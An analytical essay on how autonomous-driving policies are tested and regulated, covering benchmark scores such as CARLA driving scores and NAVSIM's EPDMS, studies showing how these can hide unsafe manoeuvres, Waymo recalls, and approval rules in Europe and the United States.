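The score is 0 if the car did as well as the instant reaction and 1 if it did only as well as the delayed one. Suppose the reference values are 4 seconds for the instant reaction and 1 second for the delayed one. A car whose lowest TTC was 2 seconds scores 0.5, which counts as normal in the review, and one whose lowest TTC was 0.5 seconds scores 1.5, which counts as aggressive. The tester recalculates the reference values for each case, which partly answers the objection of Luo and colleagues that one fixed limit cannot suit every situation.

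Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares outcomes instead of margins in its collision avoidance testing. It simulates conflicts that other road users start and that call for urgent braking or steering. It runs its own system and a model of a human driver through the same conflicts, then compares their collisions and the risk of serious injury. The model represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, which is a higher standard than the average motorist.

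Unlike a plain pass rate, comparison with a reference driver does not penalize a policy for a crash that nobody could have prevented, and it gives little credit for resolving a conflict that any attentive driver would have resolved. The result still depends on how the tester combines the scenarios. Suppose that in 100 conflicts the reference driver has 12 collisions and the policy has 9, and that 5 of these occur in the same conflicts. The policy has fewer collisions, but an attentive human would have avoided 4 of them. The policy passes if the tester compares totals, but fails if it must avoid every collision that the reference driver avoids.

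Myers and Saigol object to the stricter version because it would push developers toward copying the reference driver's decisions, and because the regulator would have to write and verify its own driving algorithm. The second objection applies to totals as well. A reference driver with slow reactions makes every policy look good, so outsiders need to see the model and its settings, especially when the company that built the car also builds the reference.

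Comparing responses to a conflict also leaves out how the car got into it. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes this problem in track tests of Waymo's system that were written for driver-assistance features. In a test where a child dummy steps out from behind parked cars, the system detected the dummy before the cars hid it and slowed down early, so the emergency never arose. To create an emergency, the engineers added more parked vehicles and blocked the view underneath them. They also deleted an intersection and a stop sign from the car's digital map because the car was slowing for them too. For a cut-in test, they shortened the distance from 7.5 to 3 metres.

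The system avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes. Schnelle and colleagues, who work for Waymo, conclude that such track tests in their current form do not suit a driverless system. The results support that conclusion, since a pass may only mean that the planned conflict did not take place. But most people would want the car to slow early, and a test that removes the reasons for caution measures emergency braking instead of anticipation. A tester needs both the original run, to see whether the car avoids the conflict, and the altered run, to see what the car does when it cannot avoid it.

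### Safety cases and their reviewers

A safety case is a document in which a developer uses all this evidence to justify a decision. The top claim might be that a truck is safe enough to haul freight between two cities at night. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the policy yields to stopped emergency vehicles, that the simulator represents the route's traffic well enough, and that the operator will notice if an update changes the driving. Each needs its own evidence. A pass rate can support one claim and a trajectory review another, and a reviewer can see which claims lack evidence.

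Adding claims to a safety case also adds doubt, because each one could be wrong. If the top claim depends on four narrower ones, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. A long list of tests has the opposite problem of wrongly failing good policies. A policy with a 95% chance of passing each of 14 independent tests would fail at least one about half the time. More evidence helps only if the developer has considered how the errors combine.

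Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, had the engineering firm Edge Case review its safety case. According to *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, the firm spent three months reviewing the structure of the argument and a representative sample of the evidence. It compared them with federal guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. The reviewers found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

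These findings all concern the document and its upkeep. A well-structured argument can still rest on a weak test, and a reviewer who samples the evidence can miss that test. The review is therefore a reason to think that Aurora manages its safety work methodically, but it is only indirect evidence of how the trucks drive.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Aurora disclosed this and said that he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. A firm with its client's chief executive on its board is still not independent in the ordinary sense. An authority that relied on such reviews would do better to choose the reviewer itself.

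### Approval rules in Europe and the United States

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, and it already contains conditions on the trajectory. Under its original text of 2020, a car at 60 km/h has to stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The car must also avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the manoeuvre was visible for long enough and the TTC as the vehicle enters the lane exceeds

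$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The formula describes a driver who reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s the limit is 0.77 seconds, so if the earlier 5-metre gap, with its TTC of 1 second, had resulted from a cut-in, the car would have had to avoid the collision. Here the trajectory measure defines which collisions are avoidable. It does not limit how close the car may come while avoiding them.

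The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles relies on a broader mix of evidence, including scenario tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on vehicles in service. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how the regulation handles systems that nobody can fully inspect. Approval holds only for a defined operating area and set of conditions. The authority tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanism of each part, and oversight continues through on-road tests and surveillance after the vehicles are on the market.

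The United States has no type approval, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Those standards are designed primarily around human-driven vehicles (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now wants to define behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, along with objective, repeatable tests and metrics that predict and track the safety outcomes of each competency. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman in July 2026 that he wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

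A test can show with that kind of certainty whether a vehicle met the pass condition, but whether the vehicle is safe enough remains a matter of probability, as the example of 10 million runs shows. A standard with only clear passes and fails would leave out the risks that Myers and Saigol treat statistically. The planned outcome metrics could cover some of those risks if NHTSA sets limits for them.

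The work is at an early stage. NHTSA planned to open it for public comment in October 2026. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026) mentions a proposal on vehicle lighting and an early December workshop on automated driving, but no notice on competencies. Morrison hopes to complete the requirements before the president's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium, announced in July 2026, to gather data for the first national performance standards. That work may well continue beyond January 2029.

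Deployment is going ahead before the standards are ready. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the same package allows Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. In a letter that month, the transport secretary also asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. Both would add evidence that no test before release can supply about how a company works and how its cars perform in service.

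Eriksson objects to the European version of this arrangement. He argues that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about how the vehicles will behave. The authority lets them onto the road and then keeps adjusting both the rules and the technology, which he says makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

The description is accurate, and better tests would not change it much. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, an authority that required proof of a low death rate before release would approve nothing. But approval on combined evidence does expose people to a risk of death that has not yet been measured. A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take a little over two years to cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Over that distance, cars exactly as safe as American drivers would be involved in about three deaths. The authority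 can limit the harm by keeping the first fleet small, requiring prompt reports of crashes and near misses, and stating in advance which results would end the approval.

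## Whether completed routes hide unsafe manoeuvres

A test result can hide an unsafe manoeuvre in three ways. The score may penalise the fault too lightly to offset the credit for distance. The score may have no term for the fault, so the run looks clean. Or the car may break no rule and touch nothing, but pass so close to someone that a slightly different run would have ended in a crash. A stricter pass condition can make up for a penalty that is too small, but it does not detect a near miss.

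### A corridor that closes

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) presents a CARLA scenario in which finishing the route can conflict with driving safely. The corridor between two parked cars narrows over twelve variants from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car's body is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues allow another 0.23 metres on each side for mirrors and a margin, for a total of 2.30 metres. They measure each corridor and certify it as passable if it is at least that wide, and otherwise as blocked. Eight corridors are passable. At the other four, the widest of which measures 2.07 metres, the car should stop.

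Six learned policies and PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, each ran three times at each corridor width. Each policy has two estimated curves. Commitment is the probability that the policy attempts a corridor of a given width, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. The width at which a curve crosses one half is a failure boundary.

TFv6, which drives from a camera, a laser scanner and radar, has a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84 metres, so it attempts roughly the corridors it can pass. BridgeDrive attempts every corridor, including the fully closed one, but passes cleanly only when the corridor is at least 2.90 metres wide. It pushed one parked car 55 metres.

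The table covers the 12 runs of each policy at the blocked widths.

| Policy | Stopped | Made contact | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TF++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| PDM-Lite | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo, a network that processes both images and language, made contact and kept driving in all 12 runs, and it had the highest mean score. The three drivers that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A car that stops gets credit only for the distance up to the blockage. Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, so a car that pushes through and finishes scores 60 after one collision and 36 after two.

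But BridgeDrive also never stopped, and its mean of 36.1 is the lowest in the table. In the fully closed corridor, BridgeDrive once scored 54.5 under the same traffic settings in which TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, so BridgeDrive's scores evidently vary a lot between runs. Hitting something therefore doesn't consistently earn a higher driving score than stopping. The problem is that a score of about 40 doesn't show whether the car stopped or hit something.

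A strict success rate counts any run with contact as a failure, but it also counts a stopped car as a failure, because that car never finishes the route. On the blocked corridors, TFv6 and SimLingo would both have a success rate of zero, although TFv6 made the right decision 12 times and SimLingo made the wrong one 12 times. Only PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects instead of images, could pass any runs here, because it squeezed through the 2.07-metre corridor without contact three times.

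Test designers can avoid the problem by using only routes that a car can complete, but then they don't learn whether the policy will stop when it has to.

### Giving credit for a correct stop

Bulat and colleagues propose a summary score, decision accuracy, that counts a stop as correct when the way is blocked. Let *G* be 1 if the policy attempts the passage and 0 if it stops, and let *C* be 1 if it passes without contact. Then

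$$DA = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[G=1, C=1 \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[G=0 \mid \text{blocked}]\Big).$$

A policy that stops in every blocked run but passes cleanly in only half of the passable ones scores ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. PDM-Lite scored about 0.75 in the corridor because it also stopped when the corridor was passable but narrower than roughly 3.1 metres.

The published figures average the corridor with two scenarios in which the car turns left across oncoming traffic. In these, the car should wait if the gap between oncoming cars is too short for even a car that is already rolling to cross with half a second to spare. Each policy met 29 such gaps. PDM-Lite waited at 13, TFv6 at 6 and BridgeDrive at 3. The other learned policies, including TF++, which had stopped at every blocked corridor, waited at none.

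PDM-Lite has the highest decision accuracy at 0.74, followed by TFv6 at 0.60. BridgeDrive has the lowest at 0.26, although its driving score of 71.8 on the same scenarios is the fourth highest. TF++ has the lowest driving score, 59.5, but a mid-range decision accuracy of 0.49.

Decision accuracy is still a pass rate, but its pass condition depends on the scenario. The blocked corridor is therefore a reason to improve pass conditions, not necessarily to review trajectories. The tester must know the right decision beforehand, which is easy with two parked cars in a simulator and harder at a junction. When Bulat and colleagues varied the time margin from 0 to 1 second and, separately, counted the 2.07-metre corridor as passable, the two best and two worst policies kept their ranks, but those in between changed order.

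The average of the two halves can also be misleading. One version of PlanT 2.0 scored 0.50 because it passed cleanly wherever it could and never stopped, but a car that never moved would get the same score.

Bulat and colleagues ran into the same problem when they retrained a navigation policy for a warehouse robot. Its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and it passed every passable gap cleanly. But in one type of aisle, the original policy had stopped at blocked gaps in all 15 runs, while the retrained one drove on and made contact in all 15. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the policy had improved, so testers who use decision accuracy should report results for passable and blocked gaps separately.

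### An expert that hits the obstacle every time

In another of the study's scenarios, a vending machine stands 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. PDM-Lite hit it in all 36 runs. TF++ passed cleanly in 8 runs, did not try to pass in 25 and made contact in 3. Yet when Bulat and colleagues compared these two with TFv6 and BridgeDrive, PDM-Lite had the highest driving score, 63.5, and TF++ the lowest, 50.8. Hitting a static object once usually multiplies the score by 0.65, so a completed route still scores 65, while a car that does not try to pass loses credit for the rest of the route.

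In this scenario, the strict pass condition, which counts only passes without contact, is the better measure. It ranks TF++, with 8 passes, above PDM-Lite, with none, which is a more sensible order. It also counts TF++'s refusals as failures, as it should, because a car that stops for good beside a passable gap blocks the road.

TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from PDM-Lite's demonstrations, also hit the machine in every run. The study builds on the Fail2Drive benchmark, which uses the expert's performance to check whether a car can complete a scenario. That check would have classed this scenario as impassable.

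### Clean passes with centimetres to spare

In another scenario, a vending machine on one side and street barriers on the other narrow the road but always leave enough room to pass. TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive made a total of 42 clean passes. In 15 of these, the car cleared a barrier by less than 0.13 metres, yet the runs still scored 86 to 97. A test that required a score of 100 would fail these runs, but not because of the clearance, which the driving score does not include.

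The corridor was wide enough for the car to keep further from the barrier in these passes. Even at the narrowest point, 2.32 metres, a centred car has 0.24 metres on each side. The 0.13-metre clearance equals the study's allowance for a mirror, so a real car's mirror might have hit the barrier. A pass rate would still count these runs as passes if a cyclist had been standing where the barrier was.

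No rule about contact can identify such runs, so the tester has to compute the clearance from the log.

### How much of the score is chance

Bulat and colleagues also ran one variant five times with the same traffic seed, which fixes the simulator's random choices. The runs still had two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results.

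The gap of more than 20 points therefore came entirely from what happened after the car hit something. A reviewer who examined the trajectory up to the first collision would have had the same evidence each time. This is only one example, but it suggests that driving scores are least repeatable in the runs that matter most for safety.

The study has three runs per variant, too few to separate policies with similar results. Even the intervals for PDM-Lite and TFv6 overlap (0.67 to 0.81 and 0.53 to 0.68). Decision accuracy rests on only three scenarios that include a correct stop. All the driving was simulated, and Bulat and colleagues do not claim that real vehicles have the same failure boundaries. Two cars also rarely block a road completely. The experiment shows that a driving score can hide contact, but it does not estimate how often this happens on ordinary routes.

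### Harder scenarios or a stricter score

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) changed both the scenarios and the score. Of its 100 CARLA scenarios, 75 are work zones, 10 have pedestrians who step into the road unexpectedly, and 15 have a person hidden by a vehicle, building or corner.

Their SafeDriving Score keeps the standard penalties and adds others. Touching a traffic cone or similar object in a work zone halves the route's score. The score is then multiplied by

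$$0.8^{a} \times 0.95^{b} \times 0.9^{c},$$

where *a* is the number of collisions with no braking in the preceding 20 frames (one second at CARLA's usual rate), and *b* and *c* count stretches of road on which the car strayed too far sideways, by a smaller or a larger amount. A car that hits a pedestrian without braking and completes the route would score 50 × 0.8 = 40 instead of 50. Finally, Sahu and colleagues multiply the average over all routes by a comfort score much like Bench2Drive's.

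They tested SimLingo and LEAD, a version of TFv6 with a different image network.

| Result | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, published driving score | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Bench2Drive, published success rate | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Safe2Drive, driving score | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Safe2Drive, success rate | 37% | 48% |
| Safe2Drive, with the added penalties | 36.88 | 37.58 |
| Safe2Drive, SafeDriving Score | 11.85 | 15.27 |

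Most of the loss came from the new scenarios rather than the new score. The ordinary driving score fell by more than half on those scenarios, and the safety penalties added in the new score took off only about three more points.

The last large drop comes from the comfort scores of 0.321 and 0.406, so a SafeDriving Score of 11.85 reflects jerky driving more than danger. Like Bench2Drive's, this comfort score favours a stationary car.

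Safe2Drive is therefore better evidence against Bench2Drive's choice of routes than against its scoring. The policies' weaknesses showed up in the ordinary success rate once the test contained the right scenes, and SimLingo scores better than the other policy on the new scenarios under both the old and the new measures. The comparison is limited, however, because it covers only two policies and compares their developers' published results with runs by a different team.

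Explaining the failures still required the trajectory. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD has the child in view for 1.2 seconds. During that time the car alternates between braking and accelerating, and it hits the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo has the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hits the child at 35.9 km/h.

A pass rate records both runs as failures but does not show why they failed. If SimLingo held its speed, it was about 6.5 metres away when the child appeared, and stopping from that speed takes 6.2 metres even with instant braking at 8 m/s². Any realistic reaction time would have led to a collision, so its main mistake was approaching too fast in poor visibility. LEAD had more time but failed to keep braking. A developer would have to correct these two faults in different ways.

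### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have made mistakes on public roads that would not appear in a list of collisions. It is unclear from the recall reports how much of the software responsible was learned, so these cases are evidence about how to assess self-driving cars in general, whether or not their policies are learned.

In Texas, drivers must remain stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software included a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes treated a car that was waiting correctly as an obstruction and moved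 it on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

The local school district counted more cases, listing 19 in a letter that Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects investigations, mentioned in an email to Waymo. The letter, as quoted by Government Technology, describes a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road".

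Waymo had installed a fix on all the affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the problem recurred. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its system sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

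In CARLA such a drive could score 100, because the leaderboard has no penalty for passing a school bus. Adding one would let a pass rate detect the fault without any judgement about margins. Sahu and colleagues plan to add school-bus scenarios. The test has to check that the car stays stopped for as long as the arm is out, because the car in January did stop and would have met a rule that required only a stop.

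Waiting for a collision would have been a poor way to find the problem. Even if the passes were independent, 19 without contact are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in about 15% of such passes.

### Through the cones

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

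A car that drives between two cones touches neither, so a test that counts contact would miss the manoeuvre. Safe2Drive's penalty for hitting a cone would not apply, although its penalty for straying from the lane might.

The problem continued with the new software. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries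 or collisions. Both statements can be true, because the cars could endanger workers without hitting them.

It is unclear how many of these trips would have counted as completed, because the recall reports and the NTSB's account record what the cars did at the bus or the roadworks but not whether they reached their destinations. At least one trip appears not to have ended as booked. Elliot Slade told reporters that in May his car drove through the cones, sped up and was soon being chased by the police. It then left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* adds that he took an Uber home that night. A completion rate would probably have recorded that failure, but not the reason for it. The cases therefore prove that dangerous manoeuvres can occur without a collision, but not that each one took place on an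 otherwise successful trip.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. It compares about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, from 2021 to 2024, with human driving in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

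Companies have to report scrapes that a private driver would ignore, so the researchers could not compare the databases directly. They removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, then read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies to decide which a reasonable person would have reported. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved a Waymo car operating without a driver.

The count of 64 works out to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Chance could put the count anywhere from about 49 to 82, but even at 82 the rate would be well under half the human one. *Rise of the machines* also reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. This matters because a low crash rate could otherwise come from other drivers avoiding the car.

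The result varies by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits. Waymo's cars did no driverless driving on freeways in the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. They also often drove empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people can be hurt, but does not affect the crash count.

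The study period ended before the software release to which Waymo traced the 2025 school-bus citations, and before any of the freeway incidents, so the institute's figures cannot show whether those faults raised the crash rate. More recent crash data might not show it either. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA points out that crash statistics do not record cars passing school buses or blocking emergency responders.

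Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about the overall risk of a crash. A few frightening incidents do not outweigh a 68% reduction, and a city that banned the cars because of them might have more injuries.

Some of the school-bus passes had a common cause, however. Waymo traced the behaviour behind the 12 citations to software installed across its fleet. The pass in January 2026 came after the fix and followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. None of these passes added to the crash count. Waymo's engineers found the software cause in October 2025 when they investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses.

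## Whether trajectory scores measure safe driving

A trajectory score can expose a dangerous manoeuvre that ended without a crash, but only if the score gets worse as the driving gets more dangerous. NAVSIM's re-simulation score is widely used, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

### How NAVSIM combines its terms

NAVSIM's current score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines its nine terms. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits for lane keeping, and *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives those for driving direction.

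| Term | Role | Condition for full credit | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | multiplier | Cause no collision | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | multiplier | Stay on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 |
| Driving direction (DDC) | multiplier | Travel less than 2 m the wrong way (zero credit beyond 6 m) | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | multiplier | Obey the signals | 0 or 1 |
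| Progress (EP) | weight 5 | Get as far along the route as the planner PDM-Closed | 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | weight 5 | Stay above a fixed limit | 0 or 1 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | weight 2 | Never spend more than 2 s over 0.5 m from the lane centre | 0 or 1 |
| History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) | weight 2 each | Move smoothly | 0 or 1 |

For one scene,

$$EPDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

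A plan that meets every condition except the TTC limit scores 11/16, or 69 out of 100. A plan that keeps a safe TTC but fails lane keeping and both comfort terms scores 10/16, or 62.5. The plan that comes too close to another vehicle therefore gets the better score. The TTC term is also zero whether the plan misses the limit by a little or a lot.

EPDMS reduces a trajectory to one number, much as the driving score does for a route. On NAVSIM's public ranking of March 2026, the planners SimScale and DrivoR had similar overall scores, 53.2 and 54.5, but scored 28.4 and 70.2 on extended comfort with real camera images. NAVSIM multiplies the terms for each scene before averaging across scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that, for the older version of the score, multiplying the published averages of the terms gives a different result.

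The full test has two stages. The policy first plans from a real image, and the tester scores the plan in a simulation where the surrounding cars can react. The policy then plans again from rendered images that show the scene four seconds later, from various positions. The tester scores these plans too and averages the scores, giving the most weight to positions near the point the first plan reached. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by this average, so a first-stage score of 0.8 and a second-stage average of 0.7 give 0.56.

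If the human driver in the recording scores zero on a term, the policy gets full credit for that term whatever it did. *CLOVER* (2026) describes this rule as a filter against false penalties. Cao and colleagues introduced it because map labels contain errors and because a good driver sometimes has to enter the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. However, the rule does not check whether the policy had the same reason. If the human crossed into the opposite lane to get round a parked van, a policy that drifted into oncoming traffic for no reason would still get full credit for driving direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could hide important failures, since human driving is not always a reliable standard for safety.

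### A blind policy that outscored human drivers

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, an audit published in August 2026, Wei, Yu and colleagues found that this forgiveness rule can disable several of the score's checks at once. They tested a blind policy called Ignore-All, which receives no information about the route or other road users and drives straight on as if the road were empty. Over 12,146 scenes it scored 79.6, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human drives and 67.1 for PDM-Closed, which receives the positions of other road users. Another blind policy, which follows the lanes of its route, scored 79.2.

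The cause was a numerical fault. A plan in NAVSIM is a list of positions half a second apart, and the scorer solves a system of equations to calculate the car's speed and curvature along it. On the audited software setup, the standard solver returned badly wrong results. For one input it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s, while an accurate calculation gives about 12.5 m/s. The simulated car then ended up kilometres from the road.

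The scorer runs the human drive through the same calculation, so the simulated human also left the road, and the forgiveness rule cancelled the policy's faults. For Ignore-All, the rule turned a fail into a pass in more than 99.9% of the checks on drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping.

Without those checks, the ranking depended on the remaining terms, and a car that the simulator has moved far off the road encounters few other cars. The median deviation from the planned path was 68.4 kilometres for Ignore-All, 7.2 for the human drives and 4.2 for PDM-Closed. The collision term failed in 4.9% of scenes for Ignore-All, 10.7% for the human drives and 16.7% for PDM-Closed. Choosing other weights would hardly have helped, since none gave PDM-Closed a lead of more than 0.17 points over Ignore-All.

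Wei and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing one part of the scorer at a time.

| Scorer | Human drives | PDM-Closed | Ignore-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited setup, forgiveness on | 74.0 | 67.1 | 79.6 |
| Audited setup, forgiveness off | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Motion computed directly from positions, forgiveness on | 88.9 | 86.2 | 13.3 |

Without forgiveness, the numerical fault is obvious because all scores are close to zero. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation for both the policy and the human, Ignore-All fell to last place even with forgiveness on. They offer this version as a diagnostic, not a replacement score.

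The diagnostic also shows how much of the score concerns other road users. The blind policy that follows its lanes scored 45.1, which is 31.8 points above Ignore-All and 43.8 below the human drives. Staying on the route therefore closes about two fifths of the gap between Ignore-All and the human drives, even for a policy that cannot detect other road users.

The finding does not apply to every installation. On 450 scenes, the same scorer code with newer software libraries scored Ignore-All at 12.5 and the human drives at 98.8. Wei and colleagues also rescored one published set of plans, which got 41.74 with the newer libraries and zero on the affected setup. The published score was 41.7, so it evidently came from an installation without the fault. Song and colleagues report a score of about 90 out of 100 for human driving on the same test split, which is also inconsistent with the fault.

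The audit examined one combination of hardware and software and did not rank the policies under the full two-stage score. Published evaluations rarely list their numerical libraries, so it is unclear how many have the problem. Cao and colleagues had already warned that a newer version of NumPy, a common numerical library, can change the results. They ask researchers to use the official leaderboard instead of reporting their own figures.

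### NAVSIM scores and closed-loop results

Even a correctly installed scorer may give high scores to plans that turn out badly when the policy has to keep driving. In a May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues compared the older, five-term NAVSIM score with Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score for the eight policies they found with published results on both benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.90 (p = 0.002). The table gives the correlation for each term except comfort, on which all eight policies scored at least 99.9.

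| NAVSIM term | Rank correlation with driving score | Range among the eight policies |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 | 78.7–91.3 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 | 91.9–99.0 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 92.9–97.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 97.8–99.5 |

Multiplying only progress, drivable area and the collision term gave the same correlation, 0.90. The policies differ by less than two points on the collision term, so its correlation of 0.45 doesn't show that avoiding collisions hardly matters. That estimate also depends heavily on one policy, SafeDrive, which has the best results for collisions, drivable area and TTC but only the fifth-best driving score. Without SafeDrive, it rises to about 0.67. With only eight policies, an approximate 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98, so the order of the terms is tentative.

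Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to its caution, which they say incurred penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful, because they took the driving scores from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which counts slow driving separately. Timeouts or ordinary driving errors may account for more of the gap.

Using the driving score as the target also limits what the study can show about safety. The driving score gives credit for distance, so it is unsurprising that a progress term predicts it well. The driving score can also rank hitting a parked car above stopping correctly, as in the closing corridor, and a NAVSIM score that predicted it perfectly would have the same fault.

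Cao and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 83 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two-stage score correlated with the closed-loop score at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan does not support in closed-loop tests. The planners ranged from simple constant-motion baselines to PDM-Closed, and a high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among good policies. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts how a vehicle will drive on real roads.

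### Removing the pedestrian

A plan can stay clear of a pedestrian even if the pedestrian had no influence on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by editing the pedestrian out of the camera image and comparing the policy's plans before and after. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

They ran six policies on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so they repeated each scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 m/s and again at 8 m/s. This gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of these, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person walked, so the policy should have changed its plan when the person was visible.

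Yang and colleagues counted a change as genuine avoidance if the plan moved by at least 0.5 metres on average and gained at least 0.5 metres of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. The required movement is small, since braking at about 0.5 m/s² throughout a 2.5-second plan is enough to meet the first condition. Constant braking at *a* puts the car ½*at*² behind where it would otherwise have been after *t* seconds, which averages *aT*²/6 over a plan of *T* seconds.

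In closed loop, a policy could still brake in a later plan, which this test would not record. The altered speeds are also artificial, although the result was the same at the recorded speeds, with avoidance in one of 53 cases. The finding is more credible because making the images look like night changed every policy's plans more than removing the pedestrian did. In a related test on nuScenes images, seeing the pedestrian improved a combined measure of safety by at most 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.57 from replacing the policy's plan with the recorded human drive.

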